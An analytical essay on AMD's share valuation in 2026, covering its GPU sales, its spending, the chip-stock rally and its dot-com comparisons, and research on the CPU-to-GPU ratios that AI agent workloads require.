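People who thought AMD's shares were too expensive in May 2026 had two arguments. The first was that the shares cost much more than usual relative to AMD's profits, while analysts had doubts about its GPU sales and spending. The second was that chip shares in general had risen so fast since the end of March that some strategists compared the rise to the dot-com bubble. If chip shares collapsed, AMD's shareholders could lose a lot of money even if Su's forecasts came true.

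### AMD's price compared with its own history and with Nvidia's

AMD traded at about 42 times expected profit, well above its five-year average of 30. To return to that average, the shares would have to fall 29%, to about $298, or analysts would have to raise their profit forecasts by 41%. At Nvidia's multiple of 21, AMD's share price would have been about half as high.

Faster growth than usual can justify a higher multiple. AMD (2026) reported that its non-GAAP profit per share grew 26% in 2025, and Bank of America's figures imply growth of about 75% a year from 2025 to 2027. Benzinga published the bank's multiples in *The AI Bubble That Isn't* (2026) on 26 May, when AMD's shares had risen further.

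| Company | Multiple of 2026 profit | Multiple of 2027 profit | Five-year average multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 64.6 | 36.3 | 30.2 |
| Intel | 108.3 | 76.7 | 24.9 |
| Arm | 153.1 | 109.7 | 71.5 |
| Broadcom | 32.8 | 21.7 | 20.5 |
| Nvidia | 25.2 | 17.5 | 33.6 |
| Micron | 8.8 | 6.9 | 10.1 |

AMD's multiple depends heavily on which year's profit is used, because these figures assume that profit will grow 78% in 2027. Buyers who valued the shares on 2026 profit were paying more than twice AMD's average multiple, but only 20% more than the average if they trusted the 2027 forecast.

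Growth explains less of the gap between AMD and Nvidia, because Nvidia's profit was growing fast too. Even on the profits forecast for 2027, AMD's shares cost about twice as much as Nvidia's per dollar of profit. If AMD's profit kept outgrowing Nvidia's by as much as the bank expected in 2027, AMD's shares at the May prices would still cost more per dollar of profit until 2031.

Nvidia's low multiple also suggests that many investors doubted its AI profits would last. AMD sells GPUs for the same purpose to some of the same customers, so it's hard to see why AMD's future profits should be safer. The best reply is that AMD can take business from Nvidia and Intel even if the market stops growing, whereas Nvidia already has most of its market. But AMD would have to sell many more GPUs to do that, and its GPU sales had fallen in the first quarter.

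### GPU sales and the China question

Su called the first-quarter fall in GPU revenue modest and blamed it on China. AMD sold about $390 million of its MI308 GPUs there in the fourth quarter of 2025, and in February it told investors to expect only about $100 million in the first quarter.

Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein asked whether GPU revenue had grown outside China and said it didn't feel as if it had. Hu repeated that the total had fallen because of China. According to AMD's transcript, Rasgon pointed out that this didn't answer the question, Hu said China revenue in the first quarter was "not material", and Rasgon moved on.

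Judging by AMD's published numbers, GPU sales outside China probably did grow, which makes it strange that Hu didn't just say yes. If Chinese customers bought $100 million of GPUs or less, sales there fell by $290 million to $390 million. Sales elsewhere must then have grown unless total GPU revenue fell by at least $290 million. AMD doesn't publish its GPU revenue, but if GPUs brought in half of the Data Center segment's $5.4 billion in the fourth quarter, a $290 million drop would be 11%, which few people would call modest. The percentage would be larger if GPUs brought in less than half.

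Rasgon also suspected that GPU revenue in the second quarter would still be below its level at the end of 2025. Hu confirmed only that it would grow by a double-digit percentage from the first quarter. If it grew by 10%, Rasgon would be right as long as the first-quarter fall had been more than 9%. Even if he was wrong, AMD's GPU business was growing slowly in early 2026, although the company expected it to bring in tens of billions of dollars in 2027.

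Management replied that the big increase had never been due in the first half. Su expected the first MI450 shipments in the third quarter and a much larger number in the fourth. The reply was reasonable, since slow sales of an older GPU are weak evidence about demand for a new one. But with MI450 shipments yet to begin, buyers in May had no sales figures with which to check the most important part of AMD's profit forecast.

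China also made AMD's first-quarter profit look worse than it was. AMD had earlier recorded losses on MI308 chips that US export controls prevented it from selling. In the fourth quarter it reversed about $360 million of those losses, which together with the profit on the Chinese sales added $430 million to that quarter's profit. Without that $430 million, non-GAAP gross margin would have been 55% in both quarters instead of falling from 57% to 55%, and non-GAAP operating profit would have risen by almost 5% instead of falling 11%.

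### Spending above guidance

Rasgon also complained that AMD kept spending more than it had forecast. In February, AMD guided to operating expenses of about $3.05 billion for the first quarter, according to MarketBeat. AMD (2026) reported expenses of $3.145 billion on the same non-GAAP basis, 3% above that forecast. The company then guided to $3.3 billion for the second quarter. According to VectorShift's summary of the February call, an analyst had already raised the same problem there.

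Rasgon said the spending itself didn't bother him and asked why it was so hard to forecast. Hu replied that AMD was investing aggressively because the opportunity was so large, that the investments were driving revenue, and that some costs rise automatically with sales. There is some support for Hu's explanation. Revenue beat AMD's guidance by almost 5%, so expenses came to 30.7% of revenue, slightly less than the 31.1% the guidance implied.

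AMD's operating expenses rose to 30.7% of revenue in the first quarter, from 29.8% a year earlier. Its operating margin still improved by almost one percentage point, but only because its gross margin rose by nearly two points. Higher spending used up about half of that gain. In 2025 as a whole, non-GAAP expenses rose 36% and revenue 34%. Hu described the first-quarter results as evidence of "significant operating leverage", which means that profit grows faster than sales because some costs stay fixed. But operating expenses grew faster than sales in both periods.

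On AMD's recent non-GAAP figures, operating expenses were growing faster than revenue, which was a serious problem for its long-term target. AMD was aiming for an operating margin above 35% with a gross margin of 55% to 58%, so operating expenses would have to fall to between 20% and 23% of revenue. AMD could get there if revenue tripled and spending only doubled.

Blayne Curtis of Jefferies asked why sales and administrative costs had risen 41% in a year while research and development costs had risen 39%. He would have expected AMD to need less sales effort in such a strong market. Hu said research spending would grow faster than sales and administrative costs over the full year. Su said the extra money went into selling servers and PCs to businesses, including small and medium-sized ones, which AMD had neglected. This is plausible, since first-quarter server sales to businesses had grown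 more than 50%.

Rasgon was still not pessimistic about AMD. In a note after the results, quoted in W.Media's *AMD’s Q1 revenue surges on back of AI demand, stocks rally* (2026), he contrasted AMD with shares that were rising "strictly on vibes" and praised the company for having real results.

### The chip rally of April and May

Other chip shares rose sharply alongside AMD's. SOX, the index of US-listed chip shares, rose more than 38% in April, its best month since at least October 2000, Reuters reported in the Cyprus Mail. Between the end of March and mid-May it gained 64%, while the S&P 500 gained almost 17%. AMD and the memory maker Micron more than doubled in that time and Intel nearly tripled, according to CNA's *Sizzling semiconductor trade at risk of cooling*.

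On Friday 8 May the weekly relative strength index (RSI) for SOX reached 85.5, its highest reading since March 2000. The RSI measures how one-sided recent price changes have been by comparing the average gain with the average loss, usually over 14 weeks in the weekly version. If R is the average gain divided by the average loss, the RSI is 100 − 100/(1 + R). Equal gains and losses give 50, and no losses give 100. At 85.5, the average gain was almost six times the average loss. Stocktwits' *AI Mania Drives Large-Cap Chip ETF To Unusual Overbought Levels* explains that many traders treat anything above 70 as a sign that a price has risen too far too fast.

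The RSI is calculated only from prices, so it doesn't show whether there are good reasons for a rise. Paul Ciana, an analyst at Bank of America, found seven cases of similar readings between 1995 and 2024, according to Primary Ignition's *SMH Stock Just Hit Levels Wall Street Hasn't Seen in 25 Years* (2026). In each case chip shares kept rising for a while and then fell, by 44% on average from peak to trough. The smallest fall was 18%, in 2012, and the largest was 85%, after the 2000 peak. Without the largest, the average is about 37%.

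Seven cases are too few to show much, especially since large falls are common in chip shares anyway. The signal is also nearly useless for timing, since it appeared in 1995 and 1997, years before the 2000 peak. Still, even the smallest of these falls would have wiped out AMD's whole gain of 6 May.

Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, was already betting that chip shares would fall. According to IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Bets Against Red-Hot Chip Stocks*, he bought put options on SOXX, a fund that holds chip shares. These gave him the right to sell the fund at $330 until January 2027, so they would become valuable if its market price dropped well below that level.

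He disclosed the bet on 24 April. On the next trading day SOXX fell 2%, ending a record run of 18 daily gains, as reported in Benzinga's *Michael Burry Just Did Another 'Big Short'* (2026). By 7 May he had bought more, along with options against both Nvidia and a fund of large Nasdaq companies, according to Jain (2026). The bet is weak evidence that a crash was likely. A buyer of put options can lose only what they cost, so buying them can make sense even if the chance of a large fall is well below half.

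Several strategists at large banks were worried too. Michael Hartnett of Bank of America wrote that SOX was 62% above its average over the previous 200 trading days, according to PWS. He found comparable readings only in the Nasdaq of March 2000 and in the French stock market of 1720, at the peak of the Mississippi Company bubble. In Mint's *Chip stocks are on a tear*, Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management compared the trading to that of 1998 and 1999. She advised clients to sell some of their chip shares, though she wasn't predicting a peak. In Bank of America's May survey, a record 73% of fund managers named owning chip shares as the most crowded trade in the market, which could mean that few investors were left to push prices higher.

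### How close it was to the dot-com bubble

Between August 1995 and March 2000, the Nasdaq 100 rose 718% and the S&P 500 almost tripled. By October 2002, the Nasdaq had lost over four-fifths of its value and the S&P 500 about half. The Nasdaq 100 took more than 15 years to return to its peak, according to The Edge Singapore. BullionVault (2026) reported that Intel's shares fell from $75 to about $12 and regained their old peak only in 2026.

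Intel was profitable in 2000, and investors were right that the internet would need enormous numbers of its chips. They still lost money because they had paid too much for the shares. AMD's shareholders could lose money the same way even if forecasts about AI agents prove correct.

The 2026 rally was similar in speed to the dot-com boom, though not quite as extreme. By late May SOX was up about 75% for the year and on course for its best year since 1999, according to NDTV's *The $5 Trillion Rush*. But Hartnett's figure of 62% above the 200-day average was well short of the dot-com record for chip shares, which BullionVault says briefly exceeded 100%. The Barron's article *Chip Stocks Are In a Bubble. Here's More Good News* calculated that chip shares had returned more than 900% in the five years to March 2000, and put the equivalent figure for the AI boom at 470% at the time of writing.

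The US stock market was more concentrated in chip companies in 2026 than at the 2000 peak. They made up about 14% of its value, compared with about 7% in 2000, and still did in October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip stocks now make up 14% of U.S. market cap* (2026). In the S&P 500, which includes only large companies, chip and chip equipment makers made up 18% on 11 May. Michael O'Rourke of JonesTrading calculated that chip and memory stocks had contributed about $3.6 trillion, or 70%, of the $5.1 trillion the index had gained that year.

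The large weight of chip shares in the S&P 500 was a danger for anyone who owned an index fund. If chip shares fell by Ciana's average of 44%, the index would lose about 8% even if every other share held its value. But a large weight doesn't mean the shares are overpriced, because chip companies may earn a larger part of all profits than they did in 2000.

The dot-com comparison looks weaker on valuation. On 26 May SOX traded at about 25.6 times expected profit, according to Bank of America. That multiple had hardly changed since January and was below earlier peaks of about 30. Arya concluded that the rally was "earnings-led", meaning that prices had risen because analysts expected more profit rather than because investors were paying more for each dollar of it.

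That is broadly right, but much of the expected profit was still far away. In January analysts expected the S&P 500's chip companies to earn 62% more in 2026 than in 2025. By mid-May they expected 95% more, according to LSEG. This raised the forecast for 2026 profit by about 20%, while SOX had risen 59% by 6 May. The two groups of companies aren't identical, but the gap between these increases is too large to ignore. For the multiple to have stayed the same, forecasts for 2027 must have risen much more than those for 2026.

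Arya's reply to the bubble argument works for chip shares as a group, but less well for AMD, Intel and Arm, the companies that investors expected to gain from a CPU boom. All three were more expensive than usual in the bank's table even on 2027 profits, and Intel's multiple was three times its average. Nvidia and Micron, by contrast, were cheaper than usual even on 2026 profits.

Chip companies in the S&P 500 were on course to more than double their profits in the first quarter of 2026, whereas many internet companies in 1999 had no profits. Gartner (2026), a research firm, expected worldwide chip sales to grow 64% that year to more than $1.3 trillion, though this forecast is less relevant to AMD than it seems.

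| | 2025 sales | 2026 forecast | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | $216 billion | $633 billion | 193% |
| All other chips | $589 billion | $687 billion | 17% |
| Total | $805 billion | $1,320 billion | 64% |

Memory supplies about 80% of the growth, and AMD doesn't make memory chips. Gartner expected prices for the two main kinds of memory to rise 125% and 234%, so most of the extra revenue would come from higher prices rather than more chips. This is partly bad for AMD, because expensive memory was reducing demand for PCs and game consoles. Sales of other chips, including CPUs and GPUs, were growing at a rate that is normal for a good year. AMD was growing much faster, but the evidence for that is its own results, and the $1.3 trillion figure adds little to them.

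The clearest difference from 2000 was who bought the equipment. In the late 1990s a lot of it went to young internet firms and telecoms companies that relied on money from investors and lenders, and many of them went bankrupt. In 2026 the main buyers were among the most profitable companies in the world. Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft together planned to spend about $725 billion that year on data centers and equipment. Darrell Cronk of Wells Fargo, who counted five companies, expected spending of $800 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. A year earlier the forecast had been $450 billion for each of those years.

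These companies could survive a bad investment in AI, so AMD was unlikely to end up with unpaid bills, but they could still stop ordering. If a few of them cut orders at the same time, demand could fall very quickly, and AMD's sales arrangements typically don't commit customers to a minimum amount. Nelson Yu of AllianceBernstein warned that a recession might cause the companies to cut spending. AMD was also more exposed than the totals suggest to a customer of the older kind. OpenAI, one of its two largest GPU customers, was still losing money in May and depended on investors to pay for its data centers.

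### Whether chip profits would last

The profit figures are the best reply to the bubble argument, but chip profits often look best just before they fall. When chips are scarce, prices and profits rise, and manufacturers build more factories. A new factory takes two to three years to start running, so the extra supply often arrives after demand has cooled, and prices drop. CNA's *Chipmakers' AI boom is ignoring history* (2026) gives the pandemic as a recent example. Computer sales boomed when people were stuck at home, but in 2022 demand faded, a glut followed and profit margins shrank.

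This is why a normal multiple can be misleading for chip shares. The same commentary put the sector's net margin, the percentage of sales left as profit after all costs, at 44%. If sales stayed the same but competition and new factories brought the margin down to 25%, profit would fall 43%, and a share bought at 25.6 times profit would have cost 45 times the new, lower profit. Investors apparently expected Micron's profit to fall, since they were paying only nine times profit for its shares despite its rapid sales growth.

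Optimists had reasons to think this cycle would be longer. Only three companies make nearly all of the advanced memory that AI GPUs need, and Gartner did not expect high memory prices to ease much until late 2027. Matt Morse of the investment firm Grimes and Company pointed to the leading chip companies' strong cash flow as a difference from the late 1990s. A glut in 2026 was therefore unlikely. But share prices usually fall before profits do, because investors sell when they expect new supply.

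Jim Covello, co-head of equity research at Goldman Sachs, preferred cloud companies' shares to chip makers' for reasons that don't depend on when the cycle turns. If AI earns good returns, he argued, the cloud companies that paid for it should gain more than the chip makers, whose shares had already risen so much. If AI disappoints, the cloud companies can cut their spending and keep the cash, which hurts the chip makers. The argument is weaker if AI neither clearly succeeds nor clearly fails for several years and the cloud companies keep spending for fear of falling behind, because chip makers would then do very well.

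AMD's non-GAAP net margin was 22% in the first quarter, half the sector's, and its CPU growth came mostly from selling more chips. It had less to lose than Nvidia or Micron if prices fell, but more to lose if orders did, because its May share price depended on sales several times larger than it had ever made. Su said customers were already discussing how many CPUs they would need in 2027 and 2028, which is encouraging but doesn't commit them to buying.

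Chip shares also fell without a glut. The SOX index lost 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008 (Vlastelica, 2026, *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*). Three weeks after the month ended, Gartner (2026) raised its forecast for the year's chip sales from $1.3 trillion to $1.6 trillion.

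## Whether AI agents need as many CPUs as GPUs

According to AMD's transcript, Su said on 5 May that the old CPU-to-GPU ratio of 1:4 or 1:8 was "getting closer to a 1 to 1 configuration" but that it was "very hard to call exactly". She gave no date, and her comment was vaguer than a forecast of parity. AMD's market forecast doesn't seem to depend on the ratio. Su said the forecast came from customers' long-term forecasts and from AMD's own analysis of their workloads.

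Intel had made a similar claim twelve days earlier. In Intel's *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner* (2026), Tan said customers were installing server CPUs alongside accelerators in a ratio "moving back towards the CPU", again without giving a number. Zinsner expected the number of server CPUs sold industry-wide to grow by a double-digit percentage in 2026. Both companies sell CPUs, so their agreement is weak evidence. Researchers have measured how agents use the chips, and their results support the direction of Su's claim better than the number she gave.

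### What each chip does during a task

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the CPU and memory use of the coding agent Claude Code every second as it worked on 144 bug-fixing tasks like the earlier example. The table follows a typical task, with timings from those measurements.

| Step | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Prepares a sandbox (an isolated workspace with a copy of the code) and starts the agent's software | Has nothing to do yet |
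| Planning | Sends the request to the model and waits | Runs the model, which reads the bug report and picks a first action |
| Searching files | Finds and opens a file, usually in under half a second | Waits, then runs the model on the file's contents |
| Editing | Saves the change, usually in under half a second | Runs the model to write the new code, then waits |
| Running tests | Builds and runs the program, with an average of 4 to 6 seconds per command | Waits |
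| Retrying | Runs the same tests again | Runs the model on the error messages to produce another fix |

Agents often retry commands. One agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of tasks with one model and 97% with another.

"Waits" in the table applies only to this one task. A GPU serves many agents at once, so while one agent's tests run, the GPU can work on another agent's request. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026), Zheng, Jiang and colleagues studied a commercial agent platform with more than 10,000 GPUs and found them about 75% busy during weekday daytime, despite the pauses for tools. That figure measures useful work only loosely, because it was still 61% at night, when requests fell by more than four-fifths. But it suggests that GPUs rarely sit idle just because an agent is running a tool. CPUs can switch between agents in the same way.

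A slow tool can still waste GPU memory, because the GPU usually stores an agent's conversation while the tool runs, and these conversations are long. Park, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* that 25 GB of GPU memory could hold 176 ordinary requests but only 40 from agents. If a faster CPU finishes the tool sooner, the GPU can use the memory for another agent. GPUs cost much more than CPUs, so it makes sense for a data center's owner to buy too many CPUs rather than too few.

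### How much time and energy the CPU takes

The best-known measurements come from *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025, formerly titled *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*), by Raj, Kundu and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Intel. They ran five kinds of agent on two machines, each with one GPU. The first had a 64-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000. The second had a 72-core Nvidia CPU and a faster GPU, the H200. The energy column covers only the second machine.

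| Task | Time spent on tools, first machine | Time spent on tools, faster GPU | CPU share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a 115 GB document collection | 81–83% | up to 89% | 61% |
| Computing the shapes of large molecules | 85% | 88% | 35–60% |
| Summarizing web pages | 48–55% | 40–45% | 42–57% |
| Writing and running code | 25–38% | up to 65% | 10–33% |
| Math with an online calculator | about 12% | about 23% | 11–18% |

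The energy figures leave out idle power, which was about 140 watts per chip. Including it would bring all the shares closer to half. The CPU's share of the energy used for coding was lowest when few tasks ran at once and reached 33% with 128 tasks. So even with one CPU per GPU, the GPU used most of the energy in coding, which is probably the most important commercial use of agents. *KAIROS* (2026), a paper on reducing the power used by agents, also treats GPUs as the main consumer of power.

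The highest numbers in the table depend on choices that a company could make differently. Raj and colleagues summarized web pages with an older kind of program that runs on a CPU, although an AI model on a GPU can do the same job. For document search, they compared each question with every document in the collection, while many commercial systems use approximate search, which checks far fewer documents. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) quotes Raj and colleagues as finding that tools take up to 90.6% of the time, a figure that seems to come from an earlier version of their study. It is a maximum, so it doesn't describe agents in general.

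In the coding test, the model finished its part sooner on the faster GPU, so the share of time spent running code rose from at most 38% to as much as 65%. If GPUs keep improving faster than CPUs, each GPU will need more CPU capacity to keep up. This is a good technical reason to think Su was right about the direction of change, toward more CPUs per GPU.

Other studies give lower or less clear figures for the CPU. Park and colleagues, who include researchers from AMD, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, tested three agent programs on coding, command-line and research tasks, and found that tools took 13% to 48% of the time. In the *AgentCgroup* tests, tools and start-up together took 55% to 60%, but start-up was more than half of that. Most of the start-up time went on preparing the sandbox's files, which a cloud company could probably do in advance.

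The time an agent spends outside the language model isn't always CPU time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten applications and found that in five of them, other work took about as long as the language model or longer. The most extreme was an automated research agent, which spent 90% of its time running experiments in sandboxes with GPUs. In other applications, the agent spent part of its time waiting for a search service or website to respond, which uses very little CPU or GPU.

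### How many CPUs this work requires

If tools take half of an agent's time, it doesn't follow that half of the chips should be CPUs. One CPU can run tools for hundreds of agents, while one GPU may serve only a few dozen. The number of CPUs needed for tools is roughly

CPUs per GPU = agents per GPU × CPU cores per agent ÷ cores per CPU.

A coding agent needs little CPU. In the *AgentCgroup* tests, average use was 8% or 13% of one core, depending on the model. CPU use is higher while a tool is running. *AgentLens* (2026) measured several agent programs during tool calls, and the most demanding one kept a median of about 1.4 cores busy.

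Extra cores don't help a single agent much. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of replaying 39 command-line tasks on a desktop computer. Giving the agent four cores instead of one made the CPU's part of a typical task less than 5% faster, while raising the cores' clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz made it 15% faster. Demand for cores therefore depends mainly on how many agents are running, and a customer that wants quick answers may prefer fewer, faster cores.

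*Beyond Energy* (2026) reserved 1.5 logical CPU cores for each cloud agent, based on observed use. That is 0.75 of a physical core, because most server CPU cores can run two lists of instructions at once and software counts each as two logical cores.

Document search needs more cores. In tests by Raj and colleagues, a CPU with 64 or 72 cores got little more done beyond 16 to 32 simultaneous searches, which is 2 to 4.5 cores per search. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) also found that questions requiring document retrieval gained the most from extra cores. Adiletta and colleagues reported that, in one test, such questions ran 13 times faster on eight cores than on two.

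The number of agents per GPU is even less certain. Park and colleagues filled the memory of one Nvidia H100 by running 32 agents with long conversations. The GPU typically processed 22 at once while the others waited. Raj and colleagues used a small model on a simpler task, and their GPUs' throughput kept rising substantially up to about 256 simultaneous requests. The next table gives the resulting ratios for CPUs with 192 cores, the most that AMD offered in May 2026.

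| What the owner provides | Cores per agent | Ratio with 32 agents per GPU | Ratio with 256 agents per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent's average use | 0.13 | 1:46 | 1:6 |
| The amount reserved in *Beyond Energy* | 0.75 | 1:8 | 1:1 |
| Enough for a demanding tool call at any time | 1.4 | 1:4 | 1.9:1 |
| Enough for constant document search | about 3 | 1:2 | 4:1 |

The first row is unrealistic because it assumes that agents never need the CPU at the same moment. The third assumes that they might all need it at once. These figures exclude the CPUs in head nodes. If head nodes add one CPU for every four to eight GPUs, the second and third rows give a total CPU-to-GPU ratio of between 1:4 and 1:2 for coding agents with long conversations. That is about double the old ratio, but well short of 1:1.

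AI agents could plausibly need as many CPUs as GPUs if each GPU served many more agents. Newer GPUs have several times as much memory as the H100, which lets each one serve more agents and so raises the number of CPUs needed per GPU. But AI companies also use larger models and longer conversations, which take up much of the extra memory. The table combines results from different machines, models and tasks, so it gives only a rough estimate of how many CPUs are needed.

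An experiment by Raj and colleagues tested the need for CPUs more directly. When they doubled the number of simultaneous coding tasks from 64 to 128, their machines got only 15% to 18% more done. Running the code took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long, while the model slowed by at most 18%. The CPU was the bottleneck even though each machine had one CPU for its single GPU. But these CPUs had only 64 and 72 cores, so the machines had the equivalent of about one of AMD's 192-core chips for every three GPUs. The result is good evidence that this ratio can be too low when a small model serves more than 64 coding agents at once, but not that AI data centers in general need one CPU per GPU.

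### Chips, cores, watts and dollars

A ratio of CPUs to GPUs doesn't account for the size of the chips. The table below shows what three ratios would mean for a data center with 100,000 GPUs. It uses round figures for illustration: a CPU with 192 cores that draws 500 watts and costs $10,000, and a GPU that draws 1,400 watts and costs $30,000.

| | 1:8 | 1:4 | 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 12,500 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
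| CPU cores | 2.4 million | 4.8 million | 19.2 million |
| CPU cores per GPU | 24 | 48 | 192 |
| Power drawn by CPUs | 6 MW | 13 MW | 50 MW |
| CPU share of power for both chips | 4% | 8% | 26% |
| Spending on CPUs | $125 million | $250 million | $1 billion |
| CPU share of spending on both chips | 4% | 8% | 25% |

Going from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every GPU would multiply CPU sales by eight, which is why AMD's investors were so interested in the ratio. But GPUs would still account for about three-quarters of both power and spending. The data center would need three CPUs for each GPU before spending on CPUs matched spending on GPUs.

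The ratio of CPUs to GPUs also depends on the number of cores per chip. One 64-core CPU per GPU provides as many cores as one 192-core CPU for every three GPUs. As AMD puts more cores on each chip, customers can meet the same need with fewer chips, so the ratio could stay well below 1:1 even if demand for CPU work grew very quickly. AMD wouldn't necessarily lose revenue, since it charges more for chips with more cores.

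Complete AI racks still have far fewer CPUs than GPUs. AMD's Helios has 18 CPUs for 72 GPUs, a ratio of 1:4, and Nvidia's NVL72 racks have 36 CPUs for 72 GPUs, or 1:2. Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which Raj and colleagues used as their second machine, already combines one CPU with one GPU, but neither company builds its largest systems at that ratio.

To reach one CPU per GPU, the owner of a Helios rack would therefore have to install another 54 CPUs in separate servers, and the owner of an NVL72 rack another 36. This is quite practical for many tools because they don't have to run next to the GPUs. Chang and colleagues describe a coding agent whose model runs on a GPU server and whose sandbox runs on a different machine. In one of their experiments, though, an application ran up to 4.5 times faster when parts of it were placed closer together.

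AMD would benefit if agents' tools ran on separate servers. Nvidia puts its own CPUs in its NVL72 racks, so AMD can't sell the head nodes there, but it can still sell CPUs for the servers that run the tools.

If separate servers are included, however, the ratio of CPUs to GPUs depends on which servers count as part of the AI system. *SwarmX* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial cluster that runs agents on nearly 1,000 GPUs and about a million CPU cores. That is about 1,000 cores per GPU, as many as in five of AMD's largest CPUs. Elsewhere the paper puts the number of cores at "several million", which would make the ratio higher. These figures cover the whole cluster, so they don't measure how many CPUs the agents need. A company could therefore report far more CPUs than GPUs without having bought any extra CPUs for its agents.

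### Reasons the need for CPUs may be smaller

Agents already leave much of their CPU capacity idle. Park and colleagues found that CPUs in the agents' sandboxes were idle more than 80% of the time, and records from about 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform showed similar short bursts of activity. A cloud company could put more agents on each CPU or run the agents' tools on machines it already owns.

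A server running AI agents can run out of memory before it runs out of CPU cores. The computer in the *AgentCgroup* tests had 128 GB of memory, enough for 32 to 64 agents if each is allotted its peak amount. Even 64 agents would have used only about a third of its 24 cores. A company that runs out of memory may have to buy another server, which comes with more CPUs even if it doesn't need them. CPU sales can therefore stay strong for a while even when many cores are idle, although the memory shortage of 2026 also made each additional server more expensive.

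Shutting down idle sandboxes would save memory and CPU time, but it wasn't yet economical. Using Amazon's prices, Park and colleagues estimated that shutting a sandbox down after each tool call would cut the cost of running it by 65%, but repeatedly saving and restoring its contents would raise the total bill to 4.9 times the original. An ideal system would cut the bill to about a third of the original. Cloud companies have a strong reason to build a system closer to that ideal, and if they succeed, the same number of agents will need far fewer servers.

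Better scheduling can also get more work from existing chips. Huang and colleagues reported that their system handled up to twice as many requests as its predecessor without slowing down. Raj and colleagues completed up to 1.7 times as much work in one test by limiting how many CPU-heavy tasks ran at once. Chang and colleagues eliminated 35% of redundant web searches by saving the results of earlier ones.

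However, efficiency doesn't always lower the ratio of CPUs to GPUs. If better software lets a GPU serve twice as many agents, each GPU needs twice as many CPU cores to run their tools. The ratio falls only if the CPU side improves faster than the GPU side. There is little evidence on which will improve faster, but the CPU side may have more easy savings left, because engineers have so far spent much less time making agents' tools efficient than making models efficient.

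Some tools could move entirely to GPUs. Document search is one of the easiest to move because it is largely repetitive arithmetic, which GPUs do well, provided the collection fits in their memory. Text summarization is also a good candidate. Compilers, software tests and web browsers are much harder to move because they constantly choose between different instructions. This is reassuring for AMD if demand comes from coding agents, but less so if it comes from document search, which needs the most CPU per request in these studies.

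### Whether CPU spending replaces GPU spending

Su's answer to Arya, that demand for CPUs was "largely additive", describes what customers would like to buy. Their actual purchases also depend on their budgets and how much electricity they can get.

In the example of 100,000 GPUs, the chips cost $3.1 billion in total at a ratio of one CPU to eight GPUs. If the owner moved to 1:1 without spending more, it could afford about 78,000 GPUs, 22% fewer. If electricity were the limit, the reduction would be 23%. A move from 1:8 to 1:4 would reduce the number of GPUs by only about 4%. The modest increase in CPUs that the studies of coding agents support would therefore hardly affect GPU sales, but full parity would reduce them a lot unless budgets grew.

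To keep all 100,000 GPUs and have one CPU for each GPU, the owner would have to spend 28% more on chips. Forecasts for the largest cloud companies' total spending in 2026 rose by more than three-quarters within a year, so they could afford both extra CPUs and more GPUs. Electricity supply is harder to increase quickly, but the servers that run agents' tools can go in older data centers that lack the power and cooling for the newest GPU racks.

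CPUs can also make existing GPUs more productive. In the experiments by Raj and colleagues, overloaded CPUs left the GPUs short of work. An owner with this problem gets more from spending its next million dollars on CPUs than on GPUs. Once there are enough CPUs to keep the GPUs busy, this advantage ends, and further CPUs compete with GPUs for the same money.

Su's claim of "largely additive" demand is therefore plausible as long as AI spending keeps rising. If spending stopped growing, customers would have to choose between CPUs and GPUs, and on average AMD would benefit if they chose CPUs. It had 46% of server CPU revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and less than 10% of the market for AI accelerators in late 2025. At those shares, moving $1 million from GPUs to CPUs would bring AMD about $460,000 in CPU sales and cost it less than $100,000 in GPU sales. Most of the lost GPU sales would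 be Nvidia's. But if a customer that has already chosen AMD's GPUs, such as Meta or OpenAI, bought fewer of them to pay for more CPUs, AMD would lose the full value of those GPUs and might lose the CPU sales to Intel.

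## How large the server CPU market could become

AMD gave three forecasts for the 2030 server CPU market within nine months. In November 2025 it expected about $60 billion, in May 2026 more than $120 billion, and in July about $220 billion. The July slides from AMD (2026) put the 2025 market at about $26 billion, and the two earlier forecasts started from almost the same figure. Dividing out five years of growth gives 60 ÷ 1.18⁵ = $26.2 billion for the November forecast, at 18% a year, and 120 ÷ 1.35⁵ = $26.8 billion for the May forecast, at 35% a year. The doubling from November to May therefore came from a higher growth rate, not from a larger estimate of existing sales.

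The table shows the path to each forecast, assuming steady growth from $26 billion.

| | November 2025 forecast | May 2026 forecast | July 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied yearly growth | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| 2026 | $31 billion | $35 billion | $40 billion |
| 2027 | $36 billion | $48 billion | $61 billion |
| 2028 | $43 billion | $65 billion | $94 billion |
| 2029 | $51 billion | $88 billion | $144 billion |
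| 2030 | $60 billion | $120 billion | $220 billion |

The forecasts differ by only $9 billion for 2026, so it is hard to tell from one good year which is right. In the July forecast, the market grows by $76 billion in 2030 alone, more than the entire 2030 market AMD expected in November.

### The three kinds of demand

Su divided the market into three categories on the May call. She expected sales of general-purpose CPUs to grow by a low double-digit percentage each year. Head nodes were also growing but made up a smaller part of the market. CPUs that run AI agents' tasks accounted for most of the increase.

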